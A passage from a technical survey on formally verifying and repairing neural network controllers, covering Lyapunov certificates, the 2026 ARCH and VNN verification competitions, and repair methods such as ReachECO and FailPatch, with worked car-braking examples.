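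A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target state. V must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. In the speed example, V could be (speed − 30)². If each step cuts the deviation by at least a fifth, V falls by at least 36%. Because V decreases, a system that starts in a set where V is at most c stays in that set. A Lyapunov function can therefore also prove safety, if such a set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the system is certain to settle at the target.

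For most systems, nobody can write down a suitable function by hand. Researchers therefore train a second network as V, often together with the controller, and penalise violations of the conditions. This training checks only samples, so a verifier must then check every state in the region. If it finds a state where a condition fails, the researchers add that state to the training data, then train and verify again.

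Li and colleagues explain two complications. V cannot fall at the target, where it is already zero, so the check needs a small tolerance there. V also needs to fall only inside the set that the certificate describes, which may be round, but their verifier accepts only boxes. Checking that V falls throughout the surrounding box can fail because of corners outside the set. They therefore check a weaker condition, that every state in the box either lies outside the set or is one from which V falls.

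*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) gives the network for V a structure that makes it positive away from the target whatever the weights are, so the verifier has fewer conditions to check. The method can also enlarge the certified region without retraining. The paper leaves systems with more state dimensions to future work. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses a solver to certify a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height, a system with three state variables. V decreases over a larger region than the certificate covers, so the controller is probably better than the proof shows. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls verification the main challenge in training such functions. Bounds computed from ranges of values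 are often too loose to be useful over large regions, and solvers that check formulas exactly scale badly.

### The closed-loop competition in 2026

Each year the ARCH workshop compares tools that verify neural network controllers in a closed loop. The 2026 comparison had twelve benchmarks and four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). No controller had more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or twelve inputs.

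The table below leaves out immrax, which assumes that the network updates its action continuously instead of at fixed intervals. "Refuted" means that a tool found a run that breaks the requirement. The times are for the fastest and slowest tools that reached the verdict.

| Benchmark | State variables | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | Proved | 0.5–3.2 s |
| Cart on a spring, three controllers | 4 | Proved | 0.1–66 s |
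| Unicycle | 4 | Proved | 7–11 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Proved | 0.6–4 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | Proved | 67–825 s |
| Double pendulum, second controller | 4 | Refuted | 0.4–6 s |
| Airplane | 12 | Refuted | 2–7 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | Proved | 3–7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Proved | 33–3,466 s |
| Navigating robot, two controllers | 4 | Proved | 2–412 s |
| VerticalCAS aircraft | 3, plus the last advisory | 3 of 8 cases proved, 5 refuted | Under 0.4 s |
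| Pole on a cart | 4 | Proved for a smaller starting set | 227 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unsolved | – |

In the cruise-control benchmark, the network has five layers of 20 neurons and makes ten decisions a second. The car starts at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind a slightly faster car that suddenly starts to slow down. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of 52 metres at the starting speed. All four tools proved this, and immrax took 0.12 seconds. But the proofs stop at five seconds, when the car ahead has slowed to about 23 metres per second and is still slowing.

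VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It consists of nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory. In the benchmark, the other aircraft is about 130 feet below and 25 seconds away horizontally, and the pilot is descending towards it. The two aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds. The pilot can choose from up to three accelerations each second, so there are up to 59,049 possible sequences. Some tools can't cover all of these efficiently, so the benchmark also allows two simpler versions, in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

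With the middle acceleration, the tools proved safety for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and refuted it for 25.5 and 28.5. With the worst acceleration, they proved it only for 19.5. These proofs do not cover a pilot who switches between accelerations, because a different acceleration can lead the networks to give different advice.

Better networks would not fix every refuted case. The benchmark limits upward acceleration to a third of gravity. If the aircraft is descending at 28.5 feet per second and the pilot applies that acceleration immediately, the two aircraft are still at most 97.5 feet apart after two seconds. Every starting state in that case is therefore in the losing set. At 25.5 feet per second, the closest starting positions are also in the losing set.

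The way engineers train a controller can make it much easier to verify. The navigating robot had two controllers, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and one trained using sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 boxes for the first and only 25 for the second.

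The docking problem remains unsolved even though its physics is simple. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety requirement, a speed limit that is nonlinear because it rises with the distance to the other spacecraft. The narrow margin probably matters too. In the tightest starting state, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so even slightly loose bounds make the verifier report a possible violation. JuliaReach proved safety when the range of starting velocities was halved. Balancing a pole on a cart is hard to verify because the controller makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, and each one can loosen the bounds. CORA proved that case only for a starting set 40% as wide in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3% of the original volume.

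Progress since 2025 has mostly been in speed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools on the same number of benchmarks, and the four that returned in 2026 reached essentially the same verdicts. JuliaReach cut its time for the first double-pendulum controller from 40 minutes to 14.

### Much larger networks, without the loop

Tools can handle far larger networks when they don't have to follow a closed loop. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for open-loop proofs in which the largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties in that network's benchmark, each about small changes to one image. Across the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions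 and the runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The competition ranked 13 tools, up from seven in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

One benchmark uses 45 networks that advise pilots which way to turn, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. When researchers first tried to verify them, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 checks within a limit of about two minutes each, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. But these results cover only the advice given for a set of inputs, not whether an aircraft that follows the advice stays clear of the other aircraft.

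Certificates allow these fast tools to be used on the closed loop. The cersyve benchmark combines the controller, the physics and a learned safety certificate into one network. The verifier then checks whether two inequalities hold for every state in a box. One requires that the certified set contain no unsafe state, and the other that no step leave the set. Three tools settled all 12 cases, and half of the certificates were wrong. Another benchmark tests whether a Lyapunov function decreases as a simulated quadrotor with six state variables moves in a vertical plane. Two tools settled all 80 cases, while the others that tried found some counterexamples but no proofs.

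The verifiers have bugs. In the competition, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. A wrong proof can go unnoticed, because organisers usually learn of it only when another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 image classifications by small vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the winner managed only 123. No tool found a counterexample, so the organisers could not tell whether ACT was better or mistaken.

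Rounding causes further trouble because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. In a benchmark with 50 cruise-control questions, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and two other tools reported 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property received both a proof and a counterexample, but no tool lost points for it. The rules allow this if the network's output comes within 0.0001 of violating the property when the organisers rerun the counterexample. An engineer should therefore prove her requirement with some margin, for example 5.1 metres when she needs 5. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check.

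### Where proofs stop

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most researchers believe that none exists. Each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verification tools succeed because they can usually rule out most combinations at once. Verifying the closed loop is harder still, because exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. No program can determine for every such system whether it can reach an unsafe state, however long the program runs.

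The number of state variables often limits verification more than the size of the network does. Splitting each variable's range into ten gives 100 boxes for two variables, a million for six and a trillion for twelve. The quadrotor benchmark has twelve variables, but six of them start at exactly zero, which makes it easier. CROWN-Reach split the ranges of four of the other six, which gave 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes.

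A camera makes both problems worse. It delivers thousands of pixel values, and a closed-loop proof needs a model of which images the camera can produce in each state. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, researchers replaced the camera with a generative network that produces an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The generator and controller together form a network with only four inputs, and nine tools in the open-loop competition settled all 60 questions about it. But the results hold only for images that the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, wet tarmac at sunset.

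Without such a generator, engineers can check only whether small changes to a particular image alter the network's answer. Even these checks can fail badly. In 45 of them on networks that recognise traffic signs, the winning tool found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved that the answer would stay the same.

Every closed-loop proof also depends on its model of the physics. If the real brakes are weaker than the barrier function is built for, B falls during the stop. The third condition no longer holds in general, and a car that starts with B at zero breaks the 5-metre requirement. Engineers can allow for this by proving safety for every braking rate from, say, 6 to 8, but the boxes then widen faster. Small modelling choices can also reverse the result. Three tools proved the single-pendulum controller safe when it updated its action every 0.05 seconds, but with continuous updates, immrax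 found a run that violates the requirement. The quadrotor Lyapunov benchmark uses a small network to model the physics, so a proof there applies to a real quadrotor only as far as the network matches how the quadrotor flies.

Finally, someone has to write the requirement as a formula. This is easy when the requirement is a minimum gap in metres. Nobody knows how to do it for a rule such as never passing a stopped school bus, because the formula would have to define, in terms of pixel values, every image that shows a school bus with its stop arm out.

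## Repairing a controller that fails

When a test or a failed proof reveals a run that ends in a crash, the engineer has to remove the failure without breaking what already worked, and then show that she has done both. Lu and colleagues formalize this by dividing the possible starting states into those from which the original controller succeeds and those from which it fails. The repaired controller should still succeed from every state in the first group, and from as many as possible in the second. They do not require success from every starting state, because a controller that achieves it may not exist. Their version of the problem always has a solution, since the old controller already meets the first condition even though it fixes none of the failures.

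### Finding the decision to change

Suppose the car-following controller makes two decisions a second, and one run goes like this:

| Time | Gap | Closing speed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 34 m | 20 m/s | Coast |
| 0.5 s | 24 m | 20 m/s | Brake fully |
| 1.0 s | 15 m | 16 m/s | Brake fully |
| 1.5 s | 8 m | 12 m/s | Brake fully |
| 2.0 s | 3 m | 8 m/s | Brake fully |
| 2.5 s | 0 m | 4 m/s | (Collision) |

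The last decision before the collision was to brake fully from 3 metres away. Blocking that action would have made the crash worse, because every alternative brakes less. The same is true of the decisions at 8, 15 and 24 metres. The mistake was to coast at 34 metres, where full braking would have brought the closing speed to zero with 9 metres left.

If the engineer has the formula for the losing set, she can see that half a second of coasting leaves 24 metres when the car needs 25, so she has to go back only one decision to fix the failure. If she knows only that a gap of zero is a crash, she has to work back through five decisions and try the alternatives at each.

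She also has to decide how much to change. If the car braked at only 1 metre per second squared in the first half second and fully after that, it would avoid the collision, but by less than 40 centimetres. A minimal repair can leave very little margin, so she should write the margin she needs into the requirement before she starts.

### Training the network again

The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the controller, which means training it further with the failed cases added. In one common version, the engineer uses a verifier to find failures, adds them to the training data, retrains the controller, and repeats until a proof succeeds. Kresse and colleagues point out that this loop is not guaranteed to end.

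They also tried fine-tuning without a verifier, on a simulated cruise-control task. They rewarded an ordinary network at each step according to the smallest gap so far in the run. They made five attempts, each with 200,000 more training steps, and tested ten versions of the network from each. All 50 versions still crashed in some of the runs that started close to the losing set, and in some attempts the network also got much worse at its original task.

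Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, take their training data from a safety controller. The safety controller uses a model of the physics to check each action of the learned controller, and overrides any action that no safe sequence of actions could follow. In their driving test, its calculations took 0.39 seconds on average, but the car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds, so a real car could not have relied on it. They therefore train the learned controller on the runs in which the safety controller intervened, and repeat this until there are no more interventions.

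Simply copying the interventions can cause a new failure. In a driving simulator, a car that had learned to keep to the middle of its lane at 8 metres per second skidded on a patch of ice in a roundabout and stayed outside the lane. After this repair, it returned to the lane without help. But when Zhou and colleagues removed the ice, the car cut across the inner edge of the lane, probably because it had learned to steer inwards at that spot.

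Their second method looks for safe runs that stay as close as possible to the original controller's behaviour. It minimises the squared differences between the new and old actions, subject to the safety requirement and an approximate model of the car, and then trains the controller on the resulting runs. With this repair, the car also recovered from the ice, and it kept to its lane when the ice was gone. Its speed never fell below 5.2 metres per second, compared with 2.4 after the simple repair. In another task, a car had to reach a hilltop without exceeding a speed limit there. The original controller took 83.8 steps on average but broke the limit. The controller took 89.3 steps after the simple repair and 84.9 after the closer one.

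Neither method comes with a proof. Training stops when the safety controller has not intervened in a batch of 10 or 20 runs, but even after 20 runs without an intervention, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 14%.

### Protecting what already works

Lu and colleagues require a repair to preserve what the controller already does correctly. They divide the starting states into small regions, and a verifier tries to prove for each region that the controller succeeds from every state in it. To repair a region, they repeatedly add random noise to all the controller's weights. They keep a change if it improves the controller in that region, and occasionally if it makes it slightly worse, so that the search does not get stuck. But they reject any change that makes the controller fail from even one of 100 starting states sampled from each protected region. At the end, the verifier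 checks every region again.

They tested this on an underwater vehicle that has to stay within a certain range of distances from a pipe for 30 seconds, and on a version of the hilltop task with a time limit. The table shows the number of regions in each state.

| | Vehicle, before | Vehicle, after | Hilltop, before | Hilltop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success proved | 141 | 173 | 366 | 469 |
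| Not proved, but no failure in 100 samples | 963 | 1,661 | 11 | 21 |
| Failure found | 896 | 166 | 523 | 410 |

Lu and colleagues report repairing 81.4% of the failing regions in the first task and 23.5% in the second. They count a region as repaired when the 100 samples no longer include a failure, which is much weaker than a proof. After the repair, the verifier could prove success for only 173 of the vehicle's 2,000 regions.

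The evidence for preservation is better. After the protected repair, the verifier could again prove every region it had proved before. When Lu and colleagues ran the same search without protection, it broke 9 of the proved regions in the vehicle task and 29 in the hilltop task. However, protection reduced the number of failing regions repaired in the hilltop task from 189 to 123.

However, the protected repair caused some new failures. In the hilltop task, repairing 123 of the 523 failing regions should have left 400, but 410 regions had failures afterwards. The ten additional regions must be among the 11 that had shown no failure but that the verifier could not prove. The method did not protect those 11. An engineer who uses it should protect every region that appears to work, not only those with a proof.

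The method is also slow. In the hilltop task, the verifier took about 33 minutes per region, so one pass over all 900 regions takes around 12 hours on 40 processors, and the method needs two passes.

### Adding a patch

An engineer can also repair a network without changing its weights, by adding a patch that corrects its output only in certain regions. REASSURE (Fu and Li, 2022) does this for ReLU networks by attaching a small network for each faulty region.

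Kresse and colleagues tried REASSURE on a cruise-control network. The repair changed the action in 1.2% of states, the smallest share of any method they compared, and added 2,350 parameters. But their verifier does not support the structure of the patched network, so they could not prove that the closed loop was safe. Before choosing a repair method, an engineer should check that her verifier supports the kind of network it produces.

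### How ReachECO works

In November 2026, Kresse and colleagues introduced ReachECO, a method that makes the verifier part of the repair. The name refers to the engineering change order, chip designers' term for a small correction to a finished circuit. The method requires a controller with one fixed action per cell, such as the lookup-table controllers described earlier.

1. **Forward analysis.** The program runs a reachability analysis with boxes, beginning from the starting states. A box fails if the system might enter the unsafe set before the next decision, or if the next box touches a part of the losing set that the program already knows.
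2. **Backtracking.** For each failing box, the program looks for a different action. If it finds none, it goes back to the previous box and looks for an action there, which two safe steps must now cover instead of one. In the run above, it would go back from 3 metres to 34, where it would need five safe steps in a row. If every action it can try from a box leads into the losing set, it adds that box to the losing set and never has to search it again.
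3. **Joint constraints.** The program often finds several ways to avoid a failure, and it keeps all of them as one constraint. A solver then picks one action for each cell so that all the constraints hold together, and tries to stay close to the original controller.
4. **Checking again.** The forward analysis restarts from the earliest step that the changes could affect. It continues until it finds another failure, reaches its time limit or proves safety for all time.

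To save time, the program merges boxes that lie in the same cell. This can cause false alarms, so before repairing a failure, it repeats the relevant steps without merging the boxes.

Fixes for different failures can conflict. Suppose a car is approaching a post, and fixing one failure requires it to steer left in a certain cell while fixing another requires it to steer right in the same cell. Because a cell can hold only one action, the program goes further back for one of the two failures and looks for an earlier cell in which to act. If the conflicting constraints already reach back to the starting states, it returns "unknown".

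The finished repair is a small circuit that stores a correction for each changed cell. The controller already compares every sensor reading with a series of thresholds, so a few logic gates can use the results to recognise these cells. The circuit adds the stored correction to the controller's output in these cells and zero elsewhere, so all other cells keep exactly their old actions. The patched controller responds as quickly as before.

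Changing the controller's action in one cell can also change the rest of the drive. If the car now brakes in that cell, it later reaches different states, where the old actions may never have been tested. The program therefore has to check the whole closed loop again.

### Cruise control

In the main test, a car closes on a slower one, and a gap of zero counts as a crash. Before the repair, the five lookup-table controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of their runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved that they never crash from about 96% of the closing states where the gap is below 100 metres and a crash is avoidable. The average reward, which includes a 2,000-point deduction for each crash, also rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

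The next table compares the methods. The average change in the action is on a scale on which full braking is 1.

| Method | Given the losing set? | Proved safe? | Time | States with a changed action | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning, lookup tables | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning, ordinary network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
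| REASSURE, ordinary network | Yes | Not checkable | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, full braking only | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| Fine-tuning on the smallest gap, ordinary network | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The times for the two methods without a proof cover only the repair. The two fine-tuning methods that ended in a proof used a verifier to find failures, then trained on these together with 100,000 safe examples of the old behaviour. Even so, fine-tuning the lookup tables changed the action in almost every state. Fine-tuning the ordinary network changed the action in about half the states, but the average change was no larger than ReachECO's, so many of those changes must have been small. The ordinary network was safer than most of the lookup-table controllers before repair, crashing in 12.7% of its runs. It therefore probably needed less repair, which favours REASSURE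 in the comparison.

ReachECO runs much faster when it has the losing set. With starting gaps of up to 30 metres and 11 possible actions, it took 163 seconds on average when the only losing states it could use were crashes, 29 seconds when it built up the losing set during the search, and 3 seconds when Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact set. With gaps of up to 100 metres, the search would have had to go 11 or more decisions deep, which was not feasible, so they let the program try only full braking. ReachECO did not have the losing set in that case, but it depended on someone knowing the right remedy in advance.

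The task's physics is also unrealistic. The simulated car can brake at 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so from a closing speed of 20 metres per second it stops in 2 metres, where a real car would need about 25. The comparison between repair methods is still useful, but the proofs do not apply to a real car.

### Docking a spacecraft

In the 2025 competition, no tool could certify the spacecraft docking benchmark for its full set of starting states. Kresse and colleagues trained three lookup-table controllers for it and certified all three from a larger set of starting states than the competition uses. The proofs cover more than 850 decisions, until the spacecraft has docked. The competition's problem remains open because it uses a different controller, an ordinary neural network.

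One controller needed no changes and another needed changes in five cells. The third had failed in 24% of runs from the certified region, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Each controller took between 15 and 65 minutes. To keep the search short, Kresse and colleagues had ReachECO try only the action that a simple backup controller would take to fly slowly towards the dock.

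Even a very local repair can need a large patch. The third controller's circuit uses about 6,900 lookup tables, and its patch uses another 6,400. The reachability analysis limited the patch to risky cells that the spacecraft can reach. Kresse and colleagues estimate that patching every cell from which the spacecraft could break the speed limit would have taken at least 120,000 tables, about 17 times as many as the controller uses.

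How often a controller fails can depend heavily on the starting set. The controller that needed no changes never failed in runs from the certified region, but it failed in over 4% of runs from a circle 130 metres from the dock. The proof does not rule out those failures because the runs began outside the region it covers.

### A thousand clean runs and 39 changed cells

In the Car2D task, a simulated car has to drive past two rectangular obstacles to a goal. It starts somewhere in a square with 1-metre sides and makes one decision per second. The original controller completed 1,000 random runs without failing, but the verifier could not certify it because one of the verifier's computed boxes overlapped the unsafe set at the third step.

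ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 of its 40,000 cells, and the repaired controller passed verification. It could change only the steering, with eight alternatives to choose from. Nearly all its searches needed to go only one decision ahead, but seven went three decisions ahead.

Nobody knows whether the original controller could have hit an obstacle. The sampled runs almost never visited some of the changed cells. The original controller may rarely fail there, since 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. Or the over-approximation may have been too loose and raised a false alarm. An engineer who needs a proof can accept the repair in either case, but the proof does not show that it fixed a real bug. To find out, she can run many more simulations that start in or near those cells.

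### What the theorems assume

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about ReachECO. The soundness theorem guarantees that any controller ReachECO returns as certified is safe, either for a stated number of steps or for all time. It assumes that the computed boxes contain every state the system can reach, including between decisions, and that the program rechecks every step that a change could affect. Like any closed-loop proof, it also depends on the model of the physics. In tasks with a goal, the guarantee ends when the system reaches the goal.

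According to the termination theorem, the program always stops, with either a certified controller or the answer "unknown". This holds if the numbers of cells, actions, starting boxes and time steps are finite, and if the solver finds a joint repair whenever one exists. In practice, a solver can run out of time before finding one.

The completeness theorem guarantees that ReachECO will return a certified controller if some controller with the same cells would pass all the verifier's checks from every starting box. ReachECO must try every action, or at least the actions that the passing controller would take. The theorem doesn't cover controllers that are safe but too hard for the verifier to certify. Kresse and colleagues describe trying every action as largely aspirational, and their experiments used short lists of candidates. The answer "unknown" therefore doesn't mean that the controller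 can't be repaired, and the engineer can try again with more actions or tighter boxes.

None of the theorems guarantees the smallest possible repair. Finding the smallest repair is NP-complete even in much simpler settings, so the solver searches for up to a minute for a controller close to the original and keeps the best one it finds.

### How large an area to repair

A local repair can also fail because the engineer chooses the wrong area to change. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) repair a learned barrier function, and the controller too if necessary, only inside a box around an obstacle. With their standard box, the repair took 12 to 15 seconds on a hill-climbing car and a pendulum. With a box 0.6 times as large, it failed in both tasks, presumably because the system had too little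 room to change course. With one 1.4 times as large, they had to retrain the controller inside the box, which took about 7 minutes for the car and 14 for the pendulum.

The number of state variables limits repair even more than it limits verification, because the program also has to search through alternative actions. Lu et al. and Kresse et al. repaired systems with two to four state variables. Kresse et al. call higher-dimensional systems the most important remaining challenge.

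### Repairing large robot models

Nobody can divide the camera images of a vision-language-action model into a manageable number of cells, so researchers who repair these models rely on tests. *FailPatch* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small patch to π0.5 and keeps the rest of the model frozen. The patch sits just before the final layer that produces the movements and contains eight small correction networks. For each planned stretch of movement, a selector picks one of these networks or applies no correction.

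A failed run shows that something went wrong but not what the robot should have done instead, so Yu and colleagues use two kinds of data. The correction networks learn from successful demonstrations which movements make sense. The selector learns from the robot's own runs, 50 successful and 50 failed for each task, when to step in. A language model, GPT-5.5, marks where each failed run began to go wrong. Training rewards the patch for doing nothing before that point. After it, training rewards the patch for moving the model's activations towards those from successful runs, but penalises large corrections.

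The patch raised the average success rate on four simulated tasks from 49.5% to 60.5%. On a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each of three tasks, it raised the average from 41.1% to 57.8%. The patch has 0.52% as many parameters as the model and took about three hours to train. Fine-tuning the whole model on the demonstrations reached 52.8% in simulation. Reinforcement learning reached 55.8% after about 20 hours, with 128 new practice runs for each of its 100 updates.

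Finding the decision that caused the failure matters here too. Yu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, labelling every movement in a failed run as part of a failure and fine-tuning the model with those labels. The success rate fell to 40.8%, worse than with no repair, because most failed runs begin well and many good movements were labelled as failures. Labelling only the movements after the marked point gave 46%, still below the original model. GPT-5.5's marks are usually within one stretch of movement of a human's, but both judge from what they can see. As in the braking example, the decision that caused the failure may have come earlier.

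A repair can raise the average success rate while breaking runs that used to succeed. An increase of 11 percentage points could mean that 11 runs in 100 newly succeed and none newly fail, or that 20 newly succeed and 9 newly fail. Yu and colleagues train for preservation, and this seems to help, since the success rate was 60.5% with the option of doing nothing and 56.5% without it. But the selector has to recognise trouble from the model's activations, and a simple classifier did this correctly only 74% of the time. An engineer should rerun the same starting situations before and after the repair and look at every run that used to succeed and now fails. The patched robot still fails in about 40% of its attempts, which is far too often for a safety-critical task.

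Other researchers change the model's weights. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats repair as unlearning, and aims to remove what the model has learned that leads to a recurring failure while keeping the internal features that support success. The correction is permanent, unlike one made by activation steering.

It is unclear how much such changes damage a model's other skills. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that these models forget surprisingly little as they continue to learn. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) argues that the long training needed to produce movements can cause catastrophic forgetting in the part of the model that handles images and language, so that it generalises less well. Both can be true, because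 a robot may keep the tasks it has practised and still get worse at understanding unfamiliar scenes, which a test of only the practised tasks would miss.

Some methods leave the model unchanged and help the robot recover while it is working. *ForkCast* (2026) decides after each stretch of movement whether to let the model continue or to use one of several prepared repairs. One such repair is a different camera view, which may help when something blocks the robot's view of an object. After a failure, *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) gives the model a more suitable image to aim for. These methods can rescue a run, but the fault stays in the model and can recur in the next run.

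*FLARE* (2026) distinguishes errors after which a robot can try again from errors that its task controller cannot undo, which are similar to the losing set. If the robot's hand misses an object that is still standing, it can make another attempt. If the object has fallen over, the robot first needs a separate skill to set it upright. An engineer who sees only the second kind of failure can look for the earlier movement that knocked the object over, as she would look for an earlier mistake by the car at 24 metres. She may also be able to give the robot a new action that recovers from the failure, an option she does not have with the car.

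## Adapting a controller to a new constraint

A controller with no fault can become unacceptable when conditions or requirements change. For example, rain may make the road slippery, the vehicle may carry a heavier load, or a city may lower a speed limit or close a street. The engineer then wants to add one restriction and keep everything the controller does well.

### The wet road

Suppose rain halves the braking rate b of the car in our example, from 8 to 4 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the gap it needs to brake safely, v²/(2b), doubles from 25 to 50 metres. If the controller makes two decisions a second, the car closes another 10 metres between decisions. It can safely coast only if the gap will still be at least 50 metres at the next decision, so it must brake at the first decision where the gap is below 60 metres. On the dry road, this threshold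 was 35 metres. A controller that still waits until the gap is below 35 metres will hit the car ahead at 11 to 14 metres per second.

The losing set has also grown. At this closing speed, it now includes a gap of 40 metres, which was safe on the dry road. The new braking rate must therefore take effect before the car reaches the wet stretch.

The cheapest remedy changes the operating limits and leaves the controller alone. If the closing speed never exceeds 14 metres per second, the car needs 24.5 metres on the wet road and closes 7 between decisions, so the old threshold of 35 metres is still enough. If the car has to keep its speed, the engineer has four main options:

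| Option | What she changes | What she has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with the constraint | Potentially every weight | Training, all tests and all proofs |
| Use a controller that takes the constraint as an input | One input value | Tests at the new value, unless earlier ones covered it |
| Add the constraint to a planner at run time | A formula that every plan must satisfy | The formula, and tests of the whole system |
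| Put a shield around the controller | A separate component | The shield and its proof, and tests of performance |

(Steering the network's activations would be quick, but nothing guarantees that the car would then brake in time. If a separate module decides when to brake, she may need to replace only that module.)

### Retraining, or making the constraint an input

The obvious way to retrain a network, using only examples that obey the new limit, does not ensure that the network will obey it. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) set limits on a robot's position at the extremes of the training data, so that every demonstration obeyed them, and fine-tuned two robot models, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, on these data. Averaged over four tasks, π0.5 stayed within the limits in only 51% of time steps and Fast-WAM in 23%. For π0.5, the figure ranged from 84% when lifting a pot to 20% when placing a shoe.

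Retraining, like repair, can make the controller less safe at its old task. To prevent this, *SafeAdapt* (2026) lists the safe actions for each critical state of the old task. It then computes a region of weights around the old ones in which the controller keeps choosing safe actions, and retrains only inside that region. The new controller is therefore at least as safe on the old task as the old controller. This result does not cover the new constraint, which needs separate evidence, and the region may not contain a controller that does the new task well.

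An engineer who expects a condition to vary can make it an input. In the example, the network would receive b along with the gap and the closing speed, and would be trained on many values of b. When it rains, she sets b to 4. She should not expect the network to work well at b = 2 if the training values went no lower than 3.

Research on adapting a controller to a new constraint has mostly dealt with changes to a cost threshold, which limits the total cost a controller may run up in one run, for example by speeding. Most methods that learn safe controllers from recorded data fix this threshold before training. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one controller that accepts different thresholds without retraining. Such controllers do not always follow the threshold they are given. In the tests in *GAS* (2026), CDT, an earlier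 controller of this kind, exceeded tight thresholds and became too cautious as the thresholds loosened. *CORMA* (2026) handles several thresholds at once and tests combinations that were absent from training. However, a cost threshold allows some violations, so it is better suited to limiting time spent speeding than to preventing collisions.

### Adding the constraint to a planner

Many recent robot controllers plan a short movement by starting from random noise and refining it in several steps. An engineer can add a constraint that was not part of the controller's training by correcting the plan during these steps.

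Huang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *ASAP*, do this with a function h that gives the distance from a planned point to the boundary of the safe region, positive inside the region and negative outside it. After each refinement, their program finds the smallest correction u for which

h(draft) + ∇h · u ≥ ρ.

Here ∇h is the direction in which h rises fastest. The limit ρ starts below zero and reaches zero at the last step, so early drafts are allowed to pass through an obstacle but the finished plan is not. If a draft point lies 3 centimetres inside an obstacle and ρ is −1 centimetre, the program moves the point 2 centimetres outwards and leaves the remaining centimetre for later steps. Because the condition is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

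The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm that hands an ice cream through a shop window, past a juicer that was absent from the demonstrations. In 20 trials the plans never touched the juicer, and each took 0.04 seconds to compute. An older method with a safety guarantee was equally safe but took 13.23 seconds per plan, far too long for a moving robot. When a run might have been unsafe, the researchers removed the real juicer and calculated collisions from its shape. The gradual limit also gave a higher task score, 1.00, compared with 0.80 when they corrected only the finished plan and 0.70 when they enforced the full limit at every step.

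The guarantee covers only the planned positions. The program can always find a correction because it may move a point in a plan any distance. A real machine has physical limits, such as how hard a car's tyres let it brake, so someone still has to show that the machine can follow the corrected plan.

The nearest safe movement may not complete the task. For example, an arm may avoid a glass but no longer reach the drawer handle behind it. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) therefore uses the nearest safe movement only as a starting point. If a movement is unsafe, the program finds the nearest safe one, at a distance δ, and mixes it with fresh noise. The safe movement's share of the mix is k/(k + δ), where k is a constant, so a larger correction adds more noise. The unmodified controller then refines the mix into a new movement. The program repeats this process until it produces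 a safe movement or reaches its attempt limit.

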